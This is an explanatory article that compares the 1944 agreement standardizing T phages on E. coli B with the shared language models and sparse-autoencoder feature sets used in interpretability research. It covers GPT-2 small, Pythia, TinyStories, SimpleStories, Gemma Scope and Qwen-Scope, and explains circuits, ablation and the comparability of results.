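# Shared reference models in interpretability research and the T-phage standard of 1944

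## The phage agreement of 1944 and the basic terms of interpretability

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Many of its results come from a few networks, such as the language model GPT-2 small, which anyone can download and which earlier papers partly describe. A reference model is a network with public weights that many researchers study. For the most part, nobody chose these networks on behalf of the field.

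In 1944, Max Delbrück got biologists who studied phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, to concentrate on seven viruses and one strain of bacteria. Delbrück was a German physicist who had turned to biology and was then teaching at Vanderbilt University. The arrangement is often called the Phage Treaty, but "phage agreement" is the safer term because it was probably never as formal as a treaty.

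Researchers who study the same objects can compare results and build on them, but their findings may be true only of those objects, and the objects may become outdated. The phage workers accepted this tradeoff deliberately, and enough time has passed to see how it turned out. Their case is therefore a useful test case for anyone who wants interpretability researchers to agree on a set of reference models. However, viruses and neural networks have little in common, so each point of the analogy needs its own argument.

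### Phages, hosts and plaques

A phage (short for bacteriophage) is a virus that infects bacteria. Biology Pages' *Bacteriophage Genetics* describes the closely related phages T2 and T4 as having a protein head, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre in size, that holds the DNA, and a protein tail with thin fibres. The fibres attach the particle to a bacterium, and the DNA enters the cell. The cell then produces new virus particles and bursts. Delbrück and his colleagues wanted to know how one particle could become about 200 in half an hour and, ultimately, what a gene is. The host strain is the bacterial line in which a researcher grows the phage. The choice of strain matters because a phage attacks only some bacteria, and a mutation can make a susceptible bacterium resistant.

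Researchers usually count phages by counting the holes they make in a layer of bacteria. They spread bacteria over a plate of nutrient jelly, thickly enough to grow into a continuous film, and add a few phage particles. Each particle infects a cell, and its offspring infect the neighbouring cells. After some hours this leaves a hole in the film, called a plaque, that is visible to the naked eye. If a researcher dilutes a suspension a millionfold, puts a tenth of a millilitre on the plate and finds 50 plaques, the original held about 500 million infective particles per millilitre. This calculation works because the number of plaques falls in proportion to the dilution, as Emory Ellis and Delbrück showed in 1939.

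A plaque count is valid only for a particular pairing of phage and bacterium. Delbrück's *Viruses 1950*, the proceedings of a March 1950 conference, includes a syllabus of phage methods that uses the term "low efficiency of plating" for a bacterial strain that gives a lower plaque count than the normal host.

The same is true of the other basic measurement of the time, the one-step growth experiment. A researcher mixes phage with bacteria, waits a few minutes for the particles to attach, and dilutes the mixture so much that newly released particles rarely meet an uninfected cell. She then plates a sample every few minutes. The plaque count stays constant until the infected cells begin to burst, then rises to a new level. The time before the rise is the latent period, and the ratio of the second level to the first gives the burst size, the average number of new particles per infected cell.

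If one laboratory reports a latent period of 15 minutes and another reports 40, and each uses its own phage and host, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the virus, the bacterium or the method. The choice of virus alone could account for all of it. In his essay for the 1950 volume, Salvador Luria, Delbrück's closest collaborator, gave latent periods from 13 to 45 minutes for the seven agreed phages under standard conditions.

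Until the summer of 1944, most phage researchers used phages and hosts that they had isolated themselves, which made it "almost impossible to build up a body of comparable knowledge", according to the National Academies Press' biographical memoir *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. Thomas Brock went further in a 1990 history of bacterial genetics, writing that every investigator had a private collection. BioNumbers' *Burst size, duration of latent period, morphology and plaque size of phages* quotes him. Groundless speculation and pointless polemics added to the trouble, according to Thomas Anderson, an electron microscopist who worked with Delbrück. He remembered Delbrück's early papers as a "little green island of logic in the mud-flat of conflicting reports". His recollection appears in the National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993), another chapter of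 the same memoir.

Researchers also used phage names inconsistently. In Paris in the 1930s, Vladimir Sertić and his colleague Boulgakov had tried to fix this by classifying phages. According to the biographical article *Vladimir Sertić*, they tested phages from many sources, including public waste water, and matched them to the types in their own collection. Two laboratories can use a good classification to check whether they hold the same phage, but it gives them no reason to hold the same one, which was the problem Delbrück tried to solve.

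### What the agreement fixed and what it left free

The agreement specified seven viruses, the T phages T1 to T7 ("T" for "type", according to Brock), and one host strain, *Escherichia coli* B, a laboratory line of a common gut bacterium. All seven phages kill the cells they infect, and the set includes no phages that can lie dormant in their host.

Some of the seven T phages were closely related, which limited the variety in the set. Antibodies against one phage also inactivate its close relatives, and by that test the T phages fall into four groups. Members of a group also look alike under the electron microscope. The sizes below, in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), come from the 1950 syllabus.

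| Group | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | round, 45 to 50 | slender, about 150 long |
| T2, T4, T6 | oval or a short rod, about 65 by 80 | straight, about 120 long |
| T3, T7 | round, about 45 (T3) and 51 (T7) | none, or very slender in some preparations |
| T5 | round, about 100 | distinct |

It is less clear whether the agreement also covered the growth medium and temperature. Brock and the memoir mention only the phages and the host, while some later accounts add standard experimental conditions. Standardizing these would have been useful, since T7, for example, bursts its host after about 17 minutes at 37 °C and about 30 minutes at 30 °C. By 1950 Luria was writing of "standard conditions" as if his readers knew them. But the syllabus in the same volume says that phage composition varies with the medium of the infected cells, and it cites a claim that T2 from a synthetic medium was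 about 10 percent larger than T2 from broth, so people were plainly still using more than one medium. The agreement itself probably covered only the phages and host, with the other conditions being habits that people picked up as they learned the methods from one another.

Its form is just as uncertain. In the memoir Delbrück "negotiated" the agreement; in Brock's version he "insisted". Neither account mentions a document.

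Researchers could work on any phage in the set, but they studied some more than others. T1 was the least studied of the seven, probably because it survives drying and has a history of destroying *E. coli* cultures, according to *The TolC and Lipopolysaccharide-Specific Escherichia coli Bacteriophage TLS*. *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages*, a much later study of how stored stocks change, left T1 out of its experiments for a similar reason, the risk of contamination. T2 got most of the early attention, but *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* reports that the field later switched to T4. By 1950 several different lines of ordinary, unmutated T2 were in use under the same name, so careful authors wrote T2H or T2L to show which one they meant.

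Milislav Demerec, the director of the laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, and the physicist Ugo Fano publicly described the seven phages in the spring of 1945. *Bacteriophage-Resistant Mutants in Escherichia Coli* (Demerec and Fano, 1945) is about bacteria that survive infection, which are useful for telling phages apart. If T1 kills a culture of strain B except for a few mutants, the descendants of those mutants form a strain resistant to T1, which phage workers write B/1. A phage that makes plaques on B but not on B/1 may well be T1, while one that makes plaques on both is a different phage. With a resistant strain for each of the seven, any laboratory could check which phages it had.

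The new numbers took a little while to catch on. *Mutations of Bacterial Viruses* (1945), which Luria had published two months earlier in the same journal, still used "virus α" and "virus γ" for the phages that became T1 and T2. He and Delbrück had already published on both in 1942, with strain B as host, and Delbrück had also worked on T7 under the name δ. So at least part of the set came from phages that Delbrück and Luria already had. The agreement extended a successful pair's working stock to everyone else, rather than selecting the most representative phages from a survey of those available.

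Delbrück thought that concentrating on a few phages had helped. In his review *Bacterial viruses or bacteriophages* (1946), he attributed recent progress chiefly to four things: one-step growth experiments, "the concentration of attention on a small group of bacterial viruses", the proof that resistant bacterial mutants arise without any contact with the virus, and the electron microscope. He was judging his own policy only about a year and a half after the agreement. The growth experiments (1939) and the proof about mutants (1943) came from pairs of collaborators, who needed no agreement to work on the same phage. The review is decent evidence that studying few viruses helped, but weaker evidence that the agreement did. Delbrück also made a small correction to the use of resistant strains. He found that patterns of resistance were of little value for working out which phages are related,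 whereas antibody tests agreed perfectly with the shapes in the electron microscope.

The agreement lasted because the circle was small and Delbrück held it together. At its core were Delbrück, Luria and Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis. In 1945 Delbrück started a phage course at Cold Spring Harbor that ran for 26 consecutive summers, and he was the principal instructor for the first three. More than 400 students took it, and of the 130 or so in the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Delbrück also convened the phage meetings. Eight people attended the first, at Nashville in 1947. The meetings were held at Cold Spring Harbor every year from 1950 through 1981, and attendance grew into the hundreds. These figures come from the National Academies Press memoir. Students who had learned to count plaques with T phages on strain B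 presumably had little wish to start again with a phage newly isolated from local sewage.

### Weights, activations and attention heads

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every text. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text in order to produce the output. For example, if a unit has two inputs and the weights 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give an activation of 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. With inputs of 5 and 1, the same weights give 9. Real models have millions or billions of weights, and their activations at each position in the text form long lists of numbers, or vectors.

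Publishing a model means publishing its weights. Two people who download the same file have identical weights, which no two phage laboratories could claim of their T2. People who share a model can still run it on different texts and so study different activations.

Most current language models are transformers, a design in which components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. In the sentence "Anna found her keys and put the keys in her", a head working at the final "her" might draw mostly on the activations at "Anna". The computation has two steps. First the head computes a score for every position up to the current one and converts the scores into shares that are positive and add up to 1. Then it adds up information from those positions in proportion to the shares:

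output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the share that position j receives and vⱼ is a vector that the head computes from the activations at j. The weights of the head determine both the scores and the vectors, so one head may pick out the preceding token nearly every time while another picks out names. A model has several heads in each of its layers, and the layers run one after another.

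### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of model components and their connections that is claimed to carry out one task. A well-known small circuit continues repeated sequences. If a text contains the name "Anna Kovacs" and, a page later, "Anna" again, the model should give "Kovacs" a high probability as the next token, even if the name never occurred in its training data. Two attention heads can do this together. At every position, a head in an early layer adds information about the previous token, so the activations at "Kovacs" include the information that "Anna" came before it. At the second "Anna", a head in a later layer attends most to positions that "Anna" preceded. It therefore draws information from "Kovacs" and raises the probability of that token.

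The later head can do nothing here without the earlier one, so the definition includes the connections. It also includes the word "claimed" because researchers propose a circuit and then have to test it, rather than reading it directly off the weights.

The most common test is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with a baseline value and sees what the model then gets wrong. In an invented example, the intact model gives "Kovacs" a probability of 0.8, which drops to 0.1 when the early head is ablated but only to 0.78 when an unrelated head is ablated. That is good evidence that the early head matters for this task. But some researchers use zeros as the baseline and others use the component's average output over many texts, and the two can give different drops for the same head in the same model.

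### Sparse autoencoders and features

Single units are often hard to interpret, since one unit may be active for legal citations, Korean text and the word "the" after a comma. A common explanation is that a model represents many more things than it has units, and so spreads each of them over several units as a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes an activation vector x from the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

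x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ and the offset b are the same for every text. The coefficients f₁ to fₘ depend on x. They are never negative, and most of them should be zero. In the basic version, training minimizes the squared error of the rewriting plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients.

To see what the penalty does, let x be (3, 4), let b be zero, and let the dictionary hold the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rewrite x exactly as 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), with coefficients that sum to 7, or as 5 times (0.6, 0.8), with a single coefficient of 5. The penalty is lower for the single direction. In practice x has hundreds or thousands of entries, and the dictionary may have tens of thousands of directions or more.

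Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. A person or another language model usually gives it a label in words after looking at the texts on which its coefficient is high. If those texts mention Paris, Lyon and Marseille, the label might be "French cities". If the coefficient later turns out to be high on texts that mention Geneva too, "French-speaking cities" would have been a better label. The label is an interpretation of a direction found in training, and it can be wrong even though the direction is real. The dictionary also depends on choices made in training the SAE, such as its size, the strength of the penalty and the seed, which sets the random starting point of the run. Two people who train SAEs on the same model will therefore not get quite the same features.

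That is a reason to share the SAEs along with the model, and researchers do publish collections of them, or feature sets. The closest phage equivalent is the collection of resistant strains that researchers derived from the shared host and used to examine the shared viruses. But tests on a resistant strain gave a clear result, because plaques either formed or did not, whereas a feature comes with someone's interpretation of it.

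## The models and feature sets that interpretability researchers share

A few models and feature sets recur in interpretability papers and tutorials, although nobody numbered them as Delbrück's circle numbered the T phages. What their makers published along with the weights largely determines what a researcher can find out. Some added the training data or saved copies of the model from earlier in training, while others released the finished network and little else.

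### GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four language models that OpenAI trained as one series. OpenAI announced the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training, most of them weights), in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019). The company withheld that model for fear that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive text at scale. It instead released GPT-2 small for researchers to experiment with, without the training data or the training code. The small model was the only GPT-2 that the public could download for about three months, until OpenAI released the second size in May. OpenAI's stated reasons concerned misuse, not the model's suitability for interpretability research.

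Documents differ even on the size of this model, though this does little harm because everyone downloads the same file. OpenAI first reported 117 million parameters and later 124 million, while the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the tutorial for a popular interpretability library, gives 80 million. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and its activations at each position form a vector of 768 numbers. The layers hold about 85 million parameters. A table that gives each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary its own vector holds another 38.6 million, and a similar table for the 1,024 possible positions holds 0.8 million, for a total of 124 million. The 80 million is presumably a rough count of the layers alone.

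OpenAI trained the GPT-2 models on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which it found through well-rated links on Reddit. It published only the final weights of each model and, later, a sample of the text. Researchers can therefore study how the finished network carries out a task, but not when in training the ability appeared or which texts were responsible.

The model's advantage is that it is easy to use. At four bytes per parameter it takes up about half a gigabyte, so it fits on almost any graphics card. Hugging Face, the site where most people download open models, hosts the weights on its *gpt2* page under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use. TransformerLens, a library started by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, loads the model with one line of code and gives access to all its activations. Each point in the network has a hook, where a researcher can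 insert a function that reads or replaces an activation. To ablate a head, the researcher writes a function that sets the head's values to zero. The model's loss is higher when it assigns lower probability to the actual next tokens. When the library's tutorial ablates one head in the first layer, the loss on a sample sentence rises from 3.999 to 4.117.

The tutorial then tests whether the model can supply the right name. John and Mary go to a store, Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the next token should be "John". If John gives the milk, it should be "Mary". GPT-2 small makes "John" about 72 times as probable as "Mary" in the first version, and "Mary" about 15 times as probable as "John" in the second. The logarithm of the ratio of John's probability to Mary's is 4.276 in the first version and −2.738 in the second.

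To find out where the model does this, the tutorial uses activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the second version, but replaces the activations at one layer and one position with those from the first version. She then computes

share recovered = (patched − second) / (first − second)

where each term is one of these logarithms. A patch that raises the value from −2.738 to 0.77 recovers half of the difference. Repeating this for every layer and position shows that the information sits at the second mention of a name until heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) move it to the end of the sentence.

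In the tutorial, Nanda also looks for induction heads, the kind of head that continued "Anna" with "Kovacs" in the earlier example. He gives the model a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once, and measures how strongly each head attends from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. Head 5 in layer 5 scores extremely high. Anyone who downloads the weights will find the same head in the same place, so a paper can cite a head by its layer and number, and a reader can check the claim in minutes.

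This convenience probably explains most of the model's popularity. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had already described a circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, and the tutorial points readers to it. Each such paper and tutorial made GPT-2 small a slightly better model to start with.

### Pythia and PolyPythias

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit group, built the Pythia models to study how language models change during training and with size, because they found no suitable existing family. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) required that the models and their data be public, that every model train on the same data in the same order, that the design be consistent across sizes, and that intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) be available. By their count, GPT-2 had one public checkpoint per model, and the best alternative, GPT-Neo, had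 30.

Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model. One is the untrained network, ten come from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the rest come from every 1,000th step up to 143,000. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion. The suite began with eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates, which gives 16 models. It later added two smaller sizes, with 14 million and 31 million parameters.

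Researchers can find induction heads in GPT-2 small only after they have fully formed. To learn when they form, researchers can use Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads, and test one checkpoint after another on repeated random tokens until a head starts to score high. Earlier work by Olsson and colleagues put the change at about 2.5 billion tokens, which is around step 1,200 in Pythia. The nearest checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 2,000, fall on either side of the change but don't show it in detail.

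Because the models were trained on the same texts in the same order, a difference between two sizes at step 20,000 cannot be due to the texts they have processed. Researchers can also look up which texts came before any given checkpoint. Biderman and colleagues used this to test whether a model does better on a question when the relevant terms are common in its training data. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, a correlation appeared after 65,000 steps, a little under halfway through training. It was largely absent in the smaller models. To find this, they needed several model sizes, many checkpoints and known training data.

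Researchers could also change the data and repeat part of the training run. In one experiment, they repeated the last 7 or 21 percent of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, and the models showed less gender bias on a targeted benchmark. This is much better evidence of the data's effect than a correlation. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same experiment on GPT-2, because its full training data and training code are not public.

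To keep the Pythia models consistent, their designers computed the two parts of each layer in parallel at every size, although the usual advice was against doing so in models below 6 billion parameters. They expected this to hurt the small models, but these performed about as well as comparable models from OPT, another public family. The designers also recommended measuring a model's size without its token tables, which makes a large difference for the smallest models. Pythia-70M has only 19 million parameters outside its tables. By the same measure, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small are the same size.

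With only one training run per model size, researchers can't tell whether a result is typical of the training recipe or particular to that run. The MultiBERTs and other earlier releases offered several seeds, but with fewer sizes or checkpoints. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) added nine new seeds to Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. There are now 50 runs including the originals, and the new runs have about 7,000 checkpoints. Someone who finds a circuit in Pythia-160M can now look for it in nine other models trained the same way. But each of these seeds changes both the initial weights and the order of the data, so researchers can't tell which change caused a difference between two runs.

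Accuracy on standard tests was consistent across seeds, with two exceptions among the 410-million models, whose training had been unstable. Agreement on individual answers was much lower. van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds, corrected for chance, settled at about 0.5. If two models would give the same answer by chance a quarter of the time, this means they agreed on about 62 percent of questions. Two seeds can therefore have nearly the same score and still differ on many answers, which is a reason to be careful about calling them the same model.

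Researchers still often test methods on Pythia. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a more compact kind of SAE on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, then checks whether the result carries over to Qwen2.5-3B, a newer model with 3 billion parameters.

### Models trained on children's stories

Models about the size of GPT-2 small rarely write coherent text for more than a few words. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023), both at Microsoft, asked whether such models are too small to learn English or just have too much to learn from a corpus that covers everything. To find out, they made a corpus that keeps grammar, simple facts and some reasoning but drops most of the breadth.

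Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a three-year-old would understand. Simply asking for such stories produces very repetitive ones, so they collected about 1,500 basic words and had each story use a randomly chosen verb, noun and adjective, such as "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient". They also asked for random features such as a dialogue or a bad ending. The resulting corpus has about 2 million stories.

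Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, or with a single layer, wrote fluent stories of several paragraphs after training on TinyStories. In one test, Lily asks her mother for a dog, her mother says no, and the text breaks off at "so instead she asked". A TinyStories model with four layers continued with "her dad for a cat". One with 2.5 million parameters had her ask her mother for a dog, which is grammatical but repeats the request her mother had just refused. These are single examples, and for the broader comparison Eldan and Li relied on grades from GPT-4. Still, the results are good evidence that the breadth of ordinary training text was a large part of why small models had struggled to write coherently.

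"TinyStories" introduced models with 1 to 33 million parameters and described them as substantially more interpretable than larger ones. Some attention heads attended to nearby tokens and others to related words, and many individual neurons were active on words with a common role in the sentence. This evidence comes from visualizing attention and activations, which shows what a component responds to. Ablation would be a better test of what the component contributes.

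The TinyStories corpus is at least as useful as the models. Training on it usually takes less than a day on one graphics card, so a researcher can change the network's design, train it again, and test whether a different architecture is easier to understand. She cannot do this with someone else's finished weights. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) uses the corpus to train models of a new design quickly. However, the paper notes that such simple text is unlikely to produce very intricate circuits, although circuits for tasks like name completion may still form.

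TinyStories also has faults. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, found the phrase "once upon a time" in 59 percent of the stories. The corpus has no topic labels, and it contains duplicates, garbled characters and some graphic violence.

For SimpleStories, their replacement, Finke and colleagues specified a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative device for each story, along with the first letter and part of speech of the opening word. These specifications also serve as labels, but rough ones. When the researchers had a language model guess them from the text, it got the topic right 49 percent of the time and the style 14.5 percent. The dataset has about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese. The most common four-word phrase in the English set, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5 percent of the stories.

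They also showed that faults in the corpus end up in the weights. They trained a one-layer model on each corpus, using a design that shows how strongly each input token promotes each output token. In the TinyStories model, the strongest of about 10 million input-output pairs linked the start of a text to "once". Garbled characters accounted for 6 to 10 percent of the unusually strong pairs. Someone who studied only that model might spend time explaining a mechanism caused by an encoding error.

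The SimpleStories models have 1.25 to 35 million parameters, and each trains in 12 hours or less on one graphics card. A language model rated their stories above those of TinyStories-33M. Part of the improvement comes from using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens instead of GPT-2's 50,257, which by itself raised the coherence score by nearly 27 points out of 100. Finke and colleagues did not train a model on TinyStories with an equally well-fitted vocabulary, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the training stories.

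The parameter counts in TinyStories and SimpleStories model names are not directly comparable. The "33M" in TinyStories-33M leaves out the token tables, which bring the model's total to 68 million parameters. The numbers in SimpleStories names include all parameters.

### From GPT-2 small SAEs to Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope

Early circuit research in language models relied mostly on small models. By mid-2024, researchers could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract features from models with billions of parameters (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Few people can train SAEs at that scale, so researchers came to share published feature sets as well as models.

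The contents of a feature set depend on where in the network its makers trained the SAEs. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Researchers can train an SAE on the residual stream or on the output of either part. A related tool, the transcoder, predicts the MLP's output from its input, also using a few features at a time, so it describes what the MLP computes rather than the network's state at one point. The makers also choose the number of features in the dictionary, called its width, and how many features may be active at once.

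Feature sets for GPT-2 small appeared early. Joseph Bloom released one for the residual stream in 2024, labeled "res-jb" after him, and OpenAI published another. These sets are particularly useful because researchers can compare the features with circuits and heads that others have already described in the same model.

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024 for its Gemma 2 family of open models. It includes transcoders and SAEs for the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP, according to a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Many layers have several SAEs that differ in how many features are active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests 44 released SAEs, compares two with 16,000 features each for layer 6 of the 2-billion-parameter model. The one with about 38 features active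 on average left 22.6 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained. The one with 76 active left 18.6 percent unexplained, but it gives a reader twice as many features to interpret.

In that paper, the activations also had to be prepared differently for different sets, so a downloaded set is of limited use without instructions for preparing them. Google's SAEs require leaving out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, while OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs require normalized activations.

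Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, announced on 19 December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the versions tuned for chat. It provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer, and a newer training method corrects some flaws in the first set. Researchers can use it to study refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), which they cannot study in GPT-2 small because it is not a chat model. The set also includes tools that span several layers, but their coverage is a little unclear. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* download page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model lists one of these tools as available only for the two smallest models, but also lists a folder of it for the 4-billion model.

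On that page, four selected layers have SAEs with widths of 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million. The SAEs come in three levels of activity, with 10 to 20 active features at the lowest and 60 to 150 at the highest. If every combination exists, there are 48 SAEs for the residual stream at those four layers alone. Google recommends the two middle widths and the middle level of activity for most purposes. This advice may standardize research as much as the release itself does, since most users will presumably follow it.

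The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba took a narrower approach. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes 14 groups of SAEs, all on the residual stream, for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Each group has one SAE per layer, for a total of 544. These SAEs keep only the 50 or 100 largest coefficients and set the others to zero, instead of using a penalty on the coefficients. Two of the models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights, so researchers can compare their features with those of ordinary models from the same family.

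The Qwen team is mainly interested in practical uses. In one example, a model answers an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team finds a strongly active feature for Chinese and subtracts its direction from the activations, which removes the Chinese text from the answer.

Both companies trained their SAEs on unpublished data, so outsiders can use the features but cannot repeat the training exactly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* points out that the Qwen team also discarded extremely large activations without specifying the threshold. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* addresses some of these problems with SAEs trained on public text for the chat versions of Qwen3. Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, was also trained on public data.

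### How features get their numbers

The Qwen team's feature for Chinese is number 6159, and its feature for classical Chinese is number 36398. A feature's number is its position in the dictionary, so feature 6159 is the direction d₆₁₅₉. The number is arbitrary, and another training run would order the features differently. But once the makers publish an SAE, the order is fixed and researchers can use the number as a name. They also have to give the model, the layer and the SAE, because each of the 544 SAEs in Qwen-Scope has its own feature 6159.

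Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, works something like a catalogue. Each feature has a page whose address gives the model, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and the feature's number. The page shows texts on which the feature is active and usually a label. A paper can cite a feature as precisely as a page in a book, and readers can test the feature on their own sentences without running any code. If someone corrects a label, the number stays the same. The phage names T1 to T7 were just as arbitrary and useful for the same reason, but there were few enough to remember, while a single large SAE can have a million features.

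Google recommends Neuronpedia on its download page for getting a sense of the features at different widths. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) page demonstrates safety-related features in the largest chat model.

| Object | Date | Size | What is public | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | 124 million parameters | final weights, sample of the data | circuits in a finished model |
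| Pythia | 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion, later from 14 million | weights, data and its order, 154 checkpoints per model | how mechanisms form in training |
| PolyPythias | 2025 | 14 to 410 million | as Pythia, with nine more seeds per size | whether a result depends on the seed |
| TinyStories | 2023 | 1 to 33 million, without token tables | weights, data | very small models, quick retraining |
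| SimpleStories | 2025 | 1.25 to 35 million | weights, labelled data, all code | the same, with cleaner text |
| GPT-2 small SAEs | from 2024 | one model | features | comparing features with described circuits |
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 family | features | features in mid-sized models |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion | features | chat behaviour, larger models |
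| Qwen-Scope | 2026 | seven models, 1.7 to 35 billion | features | steering and improving models |

### Adoption without an agreement

The documents that accompany these releases do not mention any agreement among laboratories to use them. EleutherAI came closest to designing a standard. Its researchers compared the existing families with their own list of requirements and wanted their suite, Pythia, to serve as a baseline for later research, but nobody else committed to working on it. Finke and colleagues consulted others at least informally about SimpleStories, and they thank five researchers for feedback and insight into "the wanted specifications for this dataset".

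Researchers might have replaced GPT-2 small early if they had chosen models purely on merit. In 2021 Karamcheti and colleagues released ten new training runs of GPT-2, with 600 checkpoints each, at two sizes, one of which matched GPT-2 small. Researchers could have used these to study several seeds and a training history for practically the same design. The TransformerLens tutorial nevertheless loads OpenAI's original, though the library offers more than 40 models. Such defaults can last a long time. The loading instructions on Google's page for the Gemma 3 SAEs still use Bloom's set for GPT-2 small as their example.

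Whoever publishes a feature set largely decides which model other researchers study. Google produced tools for its own Gemma models, and the Qwen team did the same for Qwen. Gemma Scope 2 alone involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, and a researcher who cannot train SAEs on a large model will work on whichever model already has them. Delbrück had to persuade colleagues to set aside phages they had isolated themselves and knew well. Most interpretability researchers had no language model of their own to give up, which is probably why a few shared models spread without anyone having to insist on them.

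## Comparability: what has to be held fixed

Two results are comparable if researchers can attribute the difference between them to what they varied on purpose. Suppose one laboratory grows T2 at 37 °C and another at 30 °C, and both use strain B, the same broth and the same counting method. They can then attribute a difference in latent period to temperature. If they also used different broths, they could not separate the effect of temperature from the effect of the broth.

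Comparability differs from reproducibility, which means that the same team, or anyone who runs the same code, gets the same number again. Two teams can each reproduce their own number without knowing why the two numbers differ. Comparable results don't have to repeat exactly, either. A phage worker who plates one suspension twice may count 50 plaques and then 56, because chance alone typically moves a count of 50 by about seven (the square root of 50). She can still compare her counts with other people's if she allows for that much noise. Comparability also doesn't guarantee generality, which is how far a finding in one model or organism holds in others. Perfectly comparable results on GPT-2 small may be true only of GPT-2 small.

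### Object, surroundings, procedure and measure

An unintended difference in the object, its surroundings, the procedure or the measure can spoil a comparison. A phage's surroundings are the host, the medium and the temperature, and a language model's are the prompts and the software that runs it.

| | T phages on strain B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Object | seven named viruses, though T2 stocks differed | weights identical to the last bit |
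| Surroundings | agreed host; medium and temperature probably a matter of habit | each author chooses the prompts and the software |
| Procedure | plaque counts and one-step growth, which many learned at the same course | each author chooses the ablation baseline and the search method |
| Measure | plaques, latent period, burst size | probability, accuracy or one of several scores for circuits |

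Interpretability researchers are better off than phage workers on the first row and worse off on the others. Phage workers could count plaques, but there is no equally obvious way to measure how well a circuit explains a model.

Even the choice of software can affect a comparison. By default, TransformerLens moves a constant part of each attention head's output into a single term for the whole layer. This doesn't change the model's predictions, but setting a head to zero then removes less than it would with the original weights, because the constant part remains in the layer's term. Two people can therefore "zero-ablate the same head" in the same model and do slightly different things.

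### The name task and its circuit

The best-studied circuit in any language model performs indirect object identification (IOI), the name task from the TransformerLens tutorial. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built prompts from 15 templates, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next token should be "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They filled the templates with first names, places and objects that are each one token long, so that corresponding words in prompts from the same template occupy the same token positions.

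Their main measure was the logit difference, the same log ratio of the two names' probabilities that the tutorial uses. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of prompts, but its average probability was only 49 percent because other words, such as "the", can also come next.

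Other papers give lower success rates for the same weights. GPT-2 small scored 92 percent in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which had it produce the name itself, and 79.7 percent in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). Part of the gap comes from the measure, because a model that has to produce the name can fail by producing "the", an error that a comparison of two names ignores. The prompts also differ, which can matter a lot. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions Mary a second time, the model preferred the wrong name in 23 percent of cases instead of 0.7 percent.

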